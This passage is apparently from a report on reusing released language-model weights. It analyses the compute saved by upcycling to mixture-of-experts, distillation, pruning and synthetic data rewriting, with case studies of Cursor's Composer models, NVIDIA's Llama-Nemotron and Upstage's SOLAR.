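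One of their results doesn't depend on what the release was trained on. A developer with no dense model does better by training a mixture of experts directly than by training a dense model to upcycle.

### Why some teams upcycle and others refuse

Several companies have upcycled their own models. *OLMoE* lists MiniCPM, Alibaba's Qwen2 and, reportedly, Mixtral, and notes that their developers say little about how they did it. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024), a study of billion-parameter models, also says that most earlier work is small in scale or gives few details.

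*Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Kunlun, describes upcycling a dense model with 13 billion parameters into a mixture of experts with 146 billion, of which 22 billion are active. The MMLU score rose from 62.7 to 77.4. Kunlun didn't train a model of that size from scratch for comparison, and the new training data included a lot of synthetic text, so the rise can't be credited to upcycling alone.

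One paper ran a controlled test with a dense model of 0.3 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With two thirds of the compute used to train the dense model, a mixture of experts trained from scratch did about as well as an upcycled one. With twice the dense model's compute, it did clearly better than every upcycled model. The paper recommends upcycling when the new budget is much smaller than the dense model's compute and training from scratch when it is at least twice as large.

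The lower end of that rule is less certain than it looks. The upcycled model that tied started from a checkpoint a third of the way through the dense run. The one that started from the finished dense model did worse, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to its constant learning rate, which was a tenth of the usual peak.

The Allen Institute's team upcycled a 1-billion-parameter dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens. A mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled model after 500 billion tokens and was ahead by 600 billion. *OLMoE* describes this as 25% of the dense model's compute, compared with the 120% reported by Komatsuzaki and colleagues, but 25% is the ratio of tokens. Each token takes roughly 1.7 times as much compute in a model with two active experts, so the compute ratio is nearer 43%. The release could therefore save less than 43% of the dense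 model's training compute, because at any point before the crossing, the from-scratch model needs at most 500 billion tokens to match the upcycled one.

*OLMoE* suggests several reasons for the early crossing. The dense model was heavily overtrained, at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, and may have had little room left to explore. The model it was compared with was also a different kind of model from T5 and used another routing method. An upcycled model also inherits design choices that the developer might want to change, such as how the original weights were initialised.

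The two teams' decisions conflict less than their verdicts on upcycling. The Allen Institute planned a final run of 5 trillion tokens, 2.5 times as many as its dense model had trained on, so under Wei and colleagues' rule it was right to start from random weights. Kunlun's dense model had trained on 5.2 trillion tokens, using about 4.1e23 FLOP. Twice that compute would train its mixture of experts, with 22 billion active parameters, on roughly 6 trillion tokens, so under the same rule random weights would be clearly better only for a run at least that long.

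The Allen Institute still trains its mixture-of-experts models from scratch, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) cites the OLMoE result as the reason. In a separate test on a 575-million-parameter OLMo model, *ExpertWeaver* (2026) also found that the upcycled version lost its lead with longer training.

### Making the experts differ

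If identical experts are the problem, a developer can make them differ before training resumes. Drop-Upcycling, a method from Nakamura and colleagues, copies the dense model's feed-forward weights into every expert. It then picks a random half of the neurons in each expert and replaces their incoming and outgoing weights with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals. Each expert keeps the learned weights for a different half of the neurons.

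*Drop-Upcycling* tested replacing between none and all of the neurons. Replacing 10% or 25% gave good results early in training, but 50% was best in longer runs. Replacing more than half discarded too much of what the dense model had learned. With a dense model of 1.5 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of new training, the average score over 12 Japanese and English tests was 34.5 from scratch, 37.4 with plain upcycling and 40.3 with Drop-Upcycling. Plain upcycling was still ahead of training from scratch after using 77% as much compute as the dense model's training. This contradicts *OLMoE*, where training from scratch overtook upcycling early. The dense model in *Drop-Upcycling* had less training for its size, about 650 tokens per parameter, which may explain part of the difference.

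Their largest test started from a dense model with 3.7 billion parameters:

| Model | Compute, including any dense parent (FLOP) | Compute for someone who already has the parent (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 3.7B (the parent) | 2.70e22 | 0 | 38.7 |
| Dense 3.7B with twice the tokens | 5.58e22 | 2.88e22 | 41.1 |
| Mixture of experts from scratch | 1.98e22 | 1.98e22 | 40.1 |
| Mixture of experts by Drop-Upcycling | 4.68e22 | 1.98e22 | 44.4 |
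| Dense 13B | 7.43e22 | 7.43e22 | 44.5 |

Nakamura and colleagues report that the upcycled model matched the 13-billion-parameter one with about a quarter of the compute. The figure is 63% when the parent's training is included. A developer who downloads the parent saves 5.45e22 FLOP compared with training the 13B model, twice the compute spent on the parent, but a dense 13B model is an inefficient baseline. Training the 3.7B parent and upcycling it takes only 4.68e22 FLOP in total, and compared with that route, the release saves the 2.70e22 FLOP spent on the parent. The true saving may be lower still, because the results of Liew and colleagues suggest that a mixture of experts trained from scratch with 4.68e22 FLOP, about 1.2 trillion tokens, would have beaten the two-stage route, though nobody trained one.

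Other ways of making experts differ have had mixed results. Komatsuzaki and colleagues, Liew and colleagues and the OLMoE team all added random noise to the copies and saw no benefit, while Nakamura and colleagues got 39.1 by adding noise to half of the weights. Wei and colleagues trained copies of a dense model separately on Chinese, English and code before combining them. After 90 billion tokens, the loss was less than 0.01 lower than with identical copies, and the preparation had used as much compute as 150 billion tokens of the main run.

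### Small experts and recent evidence

Newer mixtures of experts use many narrow experts instead of a few wide ones, so a developer can no longer copy the whole feed-forward network into each. NVIDIA's training library instead cuts the network into slices and duplicates them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that the router's weights are duplicated too, so the router always picks one copy of each slice and the output still equals the dense model's. *Mamoda2.5* (2026), a report on a model that handles images and video, describes filling each of 128 experts with a different random selection of 1,024 of the dense network's 14,336 neurons.

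*DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Drop-Upcycling can lose its benefit when the experts are narrow. The team upcycled Qwen3-1.7B and trained it for another 500 billion tokens. Drop-Upcycling averaged 49.1 over 11 tests with wide experts but only 21.8 with narrow ones, about the same as training from scratch (20.7). The team's own method, which scored 54.3, trains four copies of the dense model on mathematics, code, science and general text, splits each copy in two, and prevents the router from choosing both halves of the same copy.

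The gap between upcycling and training from scratch is very large here, but the from-scratch baseline is suspect. It answered only 30.5% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions correctly, while guessing would get about 50%. The paper's tables also list two different scores for the full method on a programming test, 49.0 and 25.6. A large gap is still plausible, because training on 500 billion tokens takes only about 2% of the compute that went into Qwen3-1.7B, well inside the range where Wei and colleagues recommend upcycling.

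Lou and colleagues also trained the dense model on the same new data without converting it. It finished only about 2 points behind their method and ahead of every other upcycling method they tried. The likely reason, according to *SPRI* (2026), is that random changes to the experts damage what the dense model had learned, and a developer without much new data can't repair the damage. *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this damage by freezing the dense feed-forward network and learning which half of the network's weights each expert should use. For a short training run on a heavily trained release, most of the saving comes from keeping the model's weights intact, which continued training of the dense model does without any conversion.

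## Distilling from a released model and training on its outputs

Continued training, growth and upcycling all build on the released weights. A later developer can instead train a separate model, of any size and design, on the released model's outputs. The new model contains none of the original weights, so legal rules about modified copies of a model may not cover it.

### Learning from output probabilities

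Ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for the probability it gave to the one correct token. A trained model's own prediction holds more information. After "she put the keys on the", it might put 40% on "table", 15% on "counter", 10% on "desk" and almost nothing on "elephant". In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce this whole list of probabilities from a trained one (the teacher). The loss at each position is

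L_KD = −Σ q(a) × log p(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, q(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(a) is the student's. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same formula with q set to 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Developers often mix the two losses:

L = (1 − λ) × L_data + λ × L_KD

With λ at 0 the student learns only from the text, and with λ at 1 only from the teacher.

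The method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, at every position, on text that the developer chooses. A chat interface usually returns only finished text, but someone with the weights can run the teacher alongside the student and read the probabilities directly, provided that both models use the same tokens. Storing them for later is harder. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that, with their vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, one position takes 129 kilobytes, so 2 trillion tokens of text would take about 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11, but mixing in the ordinary loss with λ set to 0.7 brought it back to within 0.01. Students that learned only from the teacher's single top choice gave their guesses more probability than their accuracy justified.

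### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They set λ to 1 throughout and fitted a law to 697 results:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N the student's parameter count and D the number of tokens used for distillation. L̃ is the loss that the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same D tokens, which a separate law predicts:

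L̃ = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

The fitted values in the distillation law are c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A = 2243, B = 24181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637 and γ = 0.764. Both laws fit the runs to within about 1%.

The law does not include the teacher's size or number of training tokens. Teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students, so a small overtrained teacher works as well as a large one with the same loss and takes less compute to run. Many released models are small and overtrained, which makes them compute-efficient teachers.

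The terms after L_T in the formula are the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. The gap widens as the teacher improves, and past some point it widens faster than the teacher's loss falls, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In a simplified mathematical model, Busbridge and colleagues trace it to teachers that use part of their limited capacity for patterns the student cannot represent instead of patterns it could have learned.

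Distillation uses less compute than ordinary training only up to a budget that grows with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training finds the best model of a given size, and distillation can at most match it. Distillation took about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training for a student of 500 million parameters and a target loss of 2.4, and about half for a student of 10 billion parameters and a target loss of 2.2. The paper gives these figures for a developer who also has to train the teacher, but it finds elsewhere that distillation never saves compute in that case, so they must apply to a teacher that already exists. Few developers would train the larger model only to a loss of 2.2, since the scaling law for ordinary training predicts that it would get there after about 19 billion tokens, or about two tokens per parameter.

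A developer who has to train the teacher saves compute only by using it several times, for instance to train a family of students. A publicly released teacher easily gets that much use, because anyone who downloads it can train students with it.

### A worked case with a free teacher

Running a teacher takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, since it needs only the forward pass. Distillation on D tokens therefore takes

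FLOP ≈ D × (6 × N_student + 2 × N_teacher)

Suppose a developer has 20 billion tokens of text and wants a model of 1 billion parameters. Ordinary training would give a loss of 2.375. The table applies the laws to three teachers the developer could download. The last column gives the compute that ordinary training, on more text, would need to match each distilled model's loss.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Compute with distillation (FLOP) | Compute from scratch (FLOP) |
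|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 512 billion tokens | 2.03 | 2.280 | 2.4e20 | 3.3e20 |
| The same model halfway through its training | 2.06 | 2.285 | 2.4e20 | 3.1e20 |
| 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 2.00 | 2.277 | 4.4e20 | 3.5e20 |

Distilling from the fully trained 3-billion-parameter teacher saves about 0.9e20 FLOP, or 28% of the from-scratch compute. Training the teacher took 9.2e21 FLOP, so the saving is about 1% of that. As the distillation budget grows, the saving peaks near 1e20 FLOP and then disappears at a budget of about 8e20, where ordinary training on 130 billion tokens does as well as distillation on 65 billion.

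The halfway checkpoint gives this developer about four fifths of the finished model's saving. The 8-billion-parameter teacher has the lowest loss, but distilling from it takes more compute than training from scratch, because running it takes more compute than training the student. These results depend on small differences between fitted curves with rounded coefficients, so the ranking of the teachers is more reliable than the exact savings.

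### Shrinking a released model

A developer who wants a smaller version of a released model can prune it instead of training a new one. Pruning removes the parts that seem to matter least, and further training helps recover lost performance, often with the original model as the teacher. One version of NVIDIA's Minitron method drops whole layers, and another narrows every layer. Sheared LLaMA learns which layers, channels and attention heads to keep for a size fixed in advance.

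*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the first Minitron paper, reports cutting a model of 15 billion parameters down to 8 and 4 billion. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than it would have from scratch, but the compute for the whole family fell only 1.8-fold because the parent still had to be trained. If all three models train on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to size, and training them separately takes 15 + 8 + 4 = 27 units. Pruning takes 15 units for the parent and 12/40 = 0.3 for the other two, and 27/15.3 is about 1.8. A developer who downloads the parent skips the 15 units. The 8-billion-parameter model would then take about a twenty-fifth of its from-scratch compute, including the compute for running the parent as a teacher.

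Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the method to two public releases, Mistral NeMo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned each teacher briefly on their own data to suit it to the text used for distillation. Other developers have pruned models of their own. *Kanana* (2025), a report on a family of Korean and English models, describes a 2.1-billion-parameter model that outperformed one trained from scratch on ten times the data. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports better results on most benchmarks with about 4.5 times less compute than a from-scratch model.

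Each of these ratios depends on how long the from-scratch model trained. If most of its tokens added little, a pruned model can match it with little training without having saved much compute. To test this in *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to half its size with several methods, and retrained each result on 50 billion more. They then trained models with the same pruned architectures from random weights, on either 50 or 250 billion tokens. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

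| Method | What it removes | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Channels and attention heads | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, channels and attention heads | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

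Every pruned model beat its counterpart trained from scratch when both received the same additional compute. With 250 billion tokens, the models trained from scratch overtook both Minitron versions and came within about 1.5 points of the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that only removing individual weights keeps its advantage, but FLAP and Sheared LLaMA also finished slightly ahead. Their comparison matches total tokens, which favours pruning because training the 8-billion-parameter parent and then the halved model takes about 1.1e22 FLOP, while training the halved model from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes 6.8e21. The model made by removing individual weights ran no faster than its parent on their hardware.

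The advantage shrinks as more parameters are removed. When depth pruning removed 81% of the parameters, leaving two layers, the pruned model did no better than random weights. Width pruning was still 5 points ahead at that ratio.

In the same experiments, extra training of the parent model added little. Xu and colleagues also halved the depth of Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B. Immediately afterward, its average score fell from 74.0 to 35.4, close to chance on several tests. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, its loss was 2.50. The halved version of their own parent, which had been trained on 200 billion tokens, reached 2.54. Training from scratch reached 2.64 with 50 billion tokens and 2.49 with 250 billion. Interpolating between the from-scratch results gives savings of about 4.7e21 FLOP from Meta's release and about 2.6e21 from the lightly trained parent.

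If Llama 3.1 8B trained on as many tokens as Llama 3 8B, about 15 trillion, Meta used some 75 times as much compute to train it as went into the lightly trained parent. The compute saved by starting from each parent is then about 27% of what was spent training the lightly trained one and well under 1% of what was spent training Meta's. After 250 billion tokens of retraining, both halved models had the same loss, 2.46. The lightly trained parent did well partly because it had learned on the same web dataset that the retraining used. Even so, a developer who wants a smaller model can get more than half of the saving Meta's parent provides from one trained with little more than 1% of the compute.

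### Using a released model to rewrite training data

Developers can also train a student on text the teacher generates. This needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, and the student can have a different vocabulary. The law of Busbridge and colleagues does not cover this method, and they warn that their findings may not apply to it.

Early projects asked a strong model to write textbooks and stories from scratch. Cosmopedia, for example, holds 39 million documents written by the open model Mixtral 8x7B. More recent projects mostly ask a smaller model to rewrite existing web pages, so the model takes its facts from the page and changes only how they are presented. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two styles of rewriting, clear encyclopedic prose and conversational questions and answers. Models can also rewrite pages as worked mathematics problems.

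*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the company DatologyAI, cites a training speed-up of more than 3 times for WRAP, the 2024 method that introduced large-scale rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's own mixture needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold speed-up. That figure reflects better source text as well as rewriting, because RedPajama is a web dataset with very little filtering and DatologyAI rewrote selected high-quality pages. The speed-up over Nemotron-Synth, NVIDIA's rewritten dataset, was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI sells data curation, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution.

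Neither figure includes the compute for rewriting, but here it would reduce the saving only slightly. Matching the RedPajama model with 157 billion fewer tokens saves about 7.5e21 FLOP. If 40% of the remaining 23.2 billion tokens were rewritten, as in the paper's comparisons with other synthetic datasets, an 8-billion-parameter rewriter would need about 3e20 FLOP, or 4% of the saving, to read the originals and write the new versions.

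Rewriting text with a released model can take more compute than training on the result. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on German models small enough for phones, describes using Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of low-graded German web text into 73 billion better ones. Models trained only on the rewritten text performed about as well as models trained on pages that had originally earned higher grades. The rewriting took an estimated 2.5e21 FLOP, twice the compute needed to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on the rewritten text. That compute is easier to justify when many models use the text, or when good text in the language has run out.

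### A rewriter need not be large

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied only the size of the model that rewrote the training data. They used Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, to turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions, then trained new models on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks and are low because the runs were short.

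| Size of new model | Rewriter: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter was too weak, but beyond 1 billion parameters, extra size brought no consistent gain, even when the new model was six times larger than its rewriter. The prompt mattered more than the rewriter's size. With a 1-billion-parameter rewriter and a 1.2-billion-parameter new model, scores ranged from 11.81 to 15.31 depending on the rewriting prompt. A 4-billion-parameter rewriter did help when a complicated prompt asked it to plan first. *BeyondWeb* likewise reports little gain from rewriters above 3 billion parameters, and no clear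 link between how good a rewriter is at other tasks and how useful its text is.

A mediocre release is therefore about as useful for rewriting as a strong one. A developer without any released model would have to train a rewriter, and the one-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues pretrained on 320 billion tokens took about 1.9e21 FLOP, a quarter of the saving in the *BeyondWeb* example. Training a rewriter would thus save more compute than it used on a single large run, so a release saves only the compute needed to train one. Once a few suitable models are public, another saves almost nothing. The rewriters in these experiments had also learned to follow instructions, which an unfinished base checkpoint can't do reliably without further training.

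Developers also use released models to grade data. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used selection of web pages, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier extended the scores to the rest of the web. Niklaus and colleagues trained identical models on pages with scores of 4 or 5 and on pages with scores of 0 or 1, and the averages were 11.82 and 8.83, respectively. That gap is larger than any they found between rewriters above the smallest size, but filtering an ordinary mixture of pages would gain less because the experiment compared the two extremes.

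Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times from curation, filtering and generated text combined, and argues that open projects should put at least 80% of their development compute into data. On that view, a released model's main contribution might be to later developers' training data.

### How weak a teacher can be

The rewriting results don't show whether a weak model can also teach through its probabilities. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They used each teacher to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, trying six values of λ and keeping the best. The table gives the change in average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, relative to the same student trained without a teacher.

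| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

A teacher with less than half the student's parameters, trained on three fifths as many tokens, still helped a little. The weaker the teacher, the lower the best λ, because the student has to rely more on the actual text. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student helped most, and of the two larger ones, the bigger helped less. A teacher with the same size and number of training tokens as the student, differing only in its random seed, raised accuracy by 1.5%.

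Distillation saves compute only if these gains are worth more than the compute used to run the teacher. The best teachers lowered the student's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on held-out text of the same kind by 4.3%. Judging by the same paper's results for ordinary training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model could match that by training on about 70 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, which takes 2e20 more FLOP. Running the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher over the 50 billion tokens takes about 4e20 FLOP, so on this measure distillation used more compute than it saved. On benchmark accuracy, the teacher of the student's own size did better. Its 4.3% gain is worth about 30 billion tokens, or 3e20 FLOP, compared with the 1.7e20 FLOP used to run it.

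Results are more mixed when the student is larger than the released model. Lu and Liu used a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher for an 8-billion-parameter student and trained each on 50 billion tokens. The student's perplexity was 0.6% worse on text like the training data but 4.8% better on average across 11 other collections, and its accuracy rose by 1.8%. The improvement on the other collections is equivalent to training on roughly 20 billion extra tokens, which would take 1e21 FLOP, while running the teacher takes 4e20. The net saving is about half the compute used to train the teacher, a far larger fraction than in any of the cases with a much smaller student. But Lu and Liu chose the best λ separately for each measure after seeing the results, which overstates the gains, and the teacher saved nothing on text like the training data.

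Students sometimes surpass their teachers, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Busbridge and colleagues saw it with teachers of up to 2.7 billion parameters when the student was larger and had enough compute. But as they distilled on more tokens, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's, because a large student that sees enough of a weak teacher's output eventually copies its mistakes too. Their law always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, so it can't reproduce this effect and probably undervalues weak teachers. A student that also learns from the text, as in the experiments of Lu and Liu, has a source of correction that pure distillation lacks.

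Weak models can also help after pretraining. In preference tuning, a developer shows a model pairs of answers to the same question and trains it to favour the better one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, so it can learn from a mediocre answer paired with a worse one and end up better than the models that wrote them. Preference tuning uses little compute compared with pretraining, so a weak release here mostly saves the effort or expense of getting good answers from people or a stronger model.

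## What developers have built on released weights

Most of the experiments on reuse added less than 1e22 FLOP to a checkpoint, often one the researchers had trained themselves. Companies that build products on other people's weights can add far more, but they rarely publish how much. A partial exception is Cursor (legally Anysphere), which makes a programming tool in which AI agents write and edit code. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, its own model for those agents.

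### Composer 2

Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture of experts from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose between three Chinese releases using three private tests. These measured how well each model answered factual questions about software, reconstructed a file after a long series of edits, and predicted Cursor's own code.

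| Candidate | Coding knowledge (% correct) | File reconstruction (error, lower is better) | Cursor's code (total loss, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose K2.5, citing its strong overall results and how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. The team left agentic coding benchmarks out of the comparison because reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much that a base model's score predicts little about the final model's. A release that performs poorly as an agent can therefore still be a good base for training one.

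Cursor then trained K2.5 in two stages, first with continued pretraining on a mixture dominated by code and then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using the same tools that Cursor's customers use. To test whether the first stage helped the second, the team continued pretraining a smaller Qwen model at three levels of compute and then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. This evidence comes from three versions of one small model, but it suggests that differences in base quality persist through a lot of later training.

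The technical report gives no compute figures. On launch day, a user of X posted a screenshot showing that Composer 2 was based on Kimi, which Cursor had not mentioned. In response, Lee Robinson, who runs developer education at Cursor, confirmed this and said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Robinson was answering critics and had a reason to stress Cursor's own share.

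Press accounts differ on what the quarter refers to. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026) reproduces a post that describes it as a quarter of the compute spent on the final model.

Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the Kimi base, which is about 3e24 FLOP with 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot made K2.5 by training the earlier Kimi K2 further. Cursor later published a chart of the compute behind Composer 2.5, the next version. According to Build Fast with AI, the chart attributes 7.5% to Kimi K2, 7.5% to K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. If K2.5 added as much compute as K2 had used, the base took about 6e24 FLOP. If that were a quarter of the pretraining compute alone, Cursor would have had to train on about 94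 trillion tokens of mostly code, six times what Moonshot used for K2. Robinson's own wording, which includes reinforcement learning, is much more plausible.

On that reading the figures are roughly these:

| Model | Base's share of compute | Compute in the base (FLOP) | Compute added by Cursor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 6e24 | 1.8e25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 6e24 | 3.4e25 |

These estimates are rough because Cursor did not define its unit and the 6ND formula leaves out the compute used to generate attempts at each task. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute this way. elie (2026), in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, independently guessed that Composer 2.5's budget was equivalent to pretraining a model of 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. That would take 6.7e25 FLOP, compared with the 4.0e25 estimated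 here.

The release of K2.5 saved Cursor at most the compute needed to reproduce that model, which is 6e24 FLOP. Without the release, a team would have needed up to a third more compute than Cursor used for Composer 2, and up to about 18% more for Composer 2.5. The actual saving is unknown because nobody trained a comparable model from scratch.

Benchmark gains don't settle the question either. In Cursor's own test setup, Composer 2 improved on its base, Moonshot's K2.5, by 25.3 points on CursorBench, a private test drawn from the work of Cursor's engineers. It gained 14.4 points on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, and 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. But its SWE-bench Multilingual score of 73.7 was only 0.7 points above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for K2.5 using a different setup. The largest gain came on CursorBench, the test most like Cursor's training data,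 so it is a poor guide to general ability.

### Cursor's move to its own base

When Robinson confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi, he also said the company would do full pretraining in future. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, built on the same K2.5 checkpoint. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new run would use about 4e26 FLOP, and the compute used to train K2.5 would equal about 1.5% of that.

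In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and trained on more than 100,000 chips, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026, *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹*). SpaceX announced at about the same time that it was buying Cursor. The model was probably Grok 4.5, which came out in July and was the first that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*).

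The new model had only about 1.4 times as many parameters as K2.5, less than the twofold growth that worked reliably in experiments. Total size alone would not have stopped Cursor from enlarging K2.5, but the number of active parameters matters more, and Cursor has not published it. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Robinson, lists Cursor's reasons for leaving open base models. Cursor wanted a larger and smarter model, control over pretraining, new data that would make the model useful beyond coding, and more reinforcement learning. A saving of 1.5% would have been a weak reason to give up any of these.

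When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX, it wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute." The released base was most useful to Cursor during that period and became less important as soon as the company had access to one of the world's largest clusters. The base still had some value, and in *Introducing Grok 4.5* Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size.

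### Smaller additions to larger bases

Other builders have added far less compute, and for them the release supplied almost everything.

NVIDIA built its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models on Meta's Llama releases in 2025. For the largest, NVIDIA pruned Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters and trained the result on roughly 150 billion tokens, first by distillation from the original and then on ordinary text. That is about 1% of the tokens Meta used to train the original. NVIDIA then applied reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Without Llama, NVIDIA would first have needed its own model of similar quality.

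Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, from scratch in 2024. For INTELLECT-3, a year later, it started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It then added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a cluster of 512 chips. Prime Intellect moved from pretraining its own model to building on released weights, the opposite direction to Cursor, because it wanted to do reinforcement learning at a larger scale than its own pretraining would have allowed.

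Developers also reuse their own weights, and Moonshot is the clearest case. By the chart's figures, K2.5 took about twice as much total compute as K2, and half of that total came from starting with K2. Moonshot had the original data, the optimiser state and the people who ran the first training, so this was probably as close to an ideal continuation as developers can get in practice. SpaceXAI and Cursor don't always continue from the same base. They trained Grok 4.7 on a new, larger base than Grok 4.6, and they did not say in their announcement whether the new base inherited any weights.

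### Model growth in production

Model growth has a shorter record. The best-known example is SOLAR 10.7B, which the Korean company Upstage published in December 2023. Upstage made two copies of Mistral 7B's 32 layers, cut the last eight from the first copy and the first eight from the second, and stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. Performance fell at first but recovered quickly with continued pretraining. The finished base model averaged 66.0 on six standard benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B.

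Upstage enlarged a strong, finished release by a factor of about 1.5, which is close to the conditions under which growth was most useful in the experiments. However, Upstage did not publish how much compute it added, and it did not train a 10.7-billion-parameter model from scratch for comparison. Some of the five points may simply come from more training on different data. Upstage used the method again in 2024 to enlarge Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium to 22 billion parameters for Solar Pro.

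The Chinese Tele-FLM project went much further. Its developers grew their own model from 52 to 102 billion parameters and then to a trillion, and published the largest version in 2024. The last step multiplied the size by about ten, far beyond the factors that worked reliably in small experiments. The project shows that such growth is technically possible, but whether growing the model saved compute is unclear, because there is no trillion-parameter model trained from scratch for comparison.

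Apart from InfiX-V1, few large published runs have enlarged a trained checkpoint, probably for several reasons. A developer planning to use a thousand times as much compute as the largest experiment on such enlargement would be relying on a method nobody has tested at that scale, and would save perhaps 20% if it also had to train the smaller model. Enlarging someone else's model also means keeping its tokenizer, type of attention and training data, which Cursor wanted to control.

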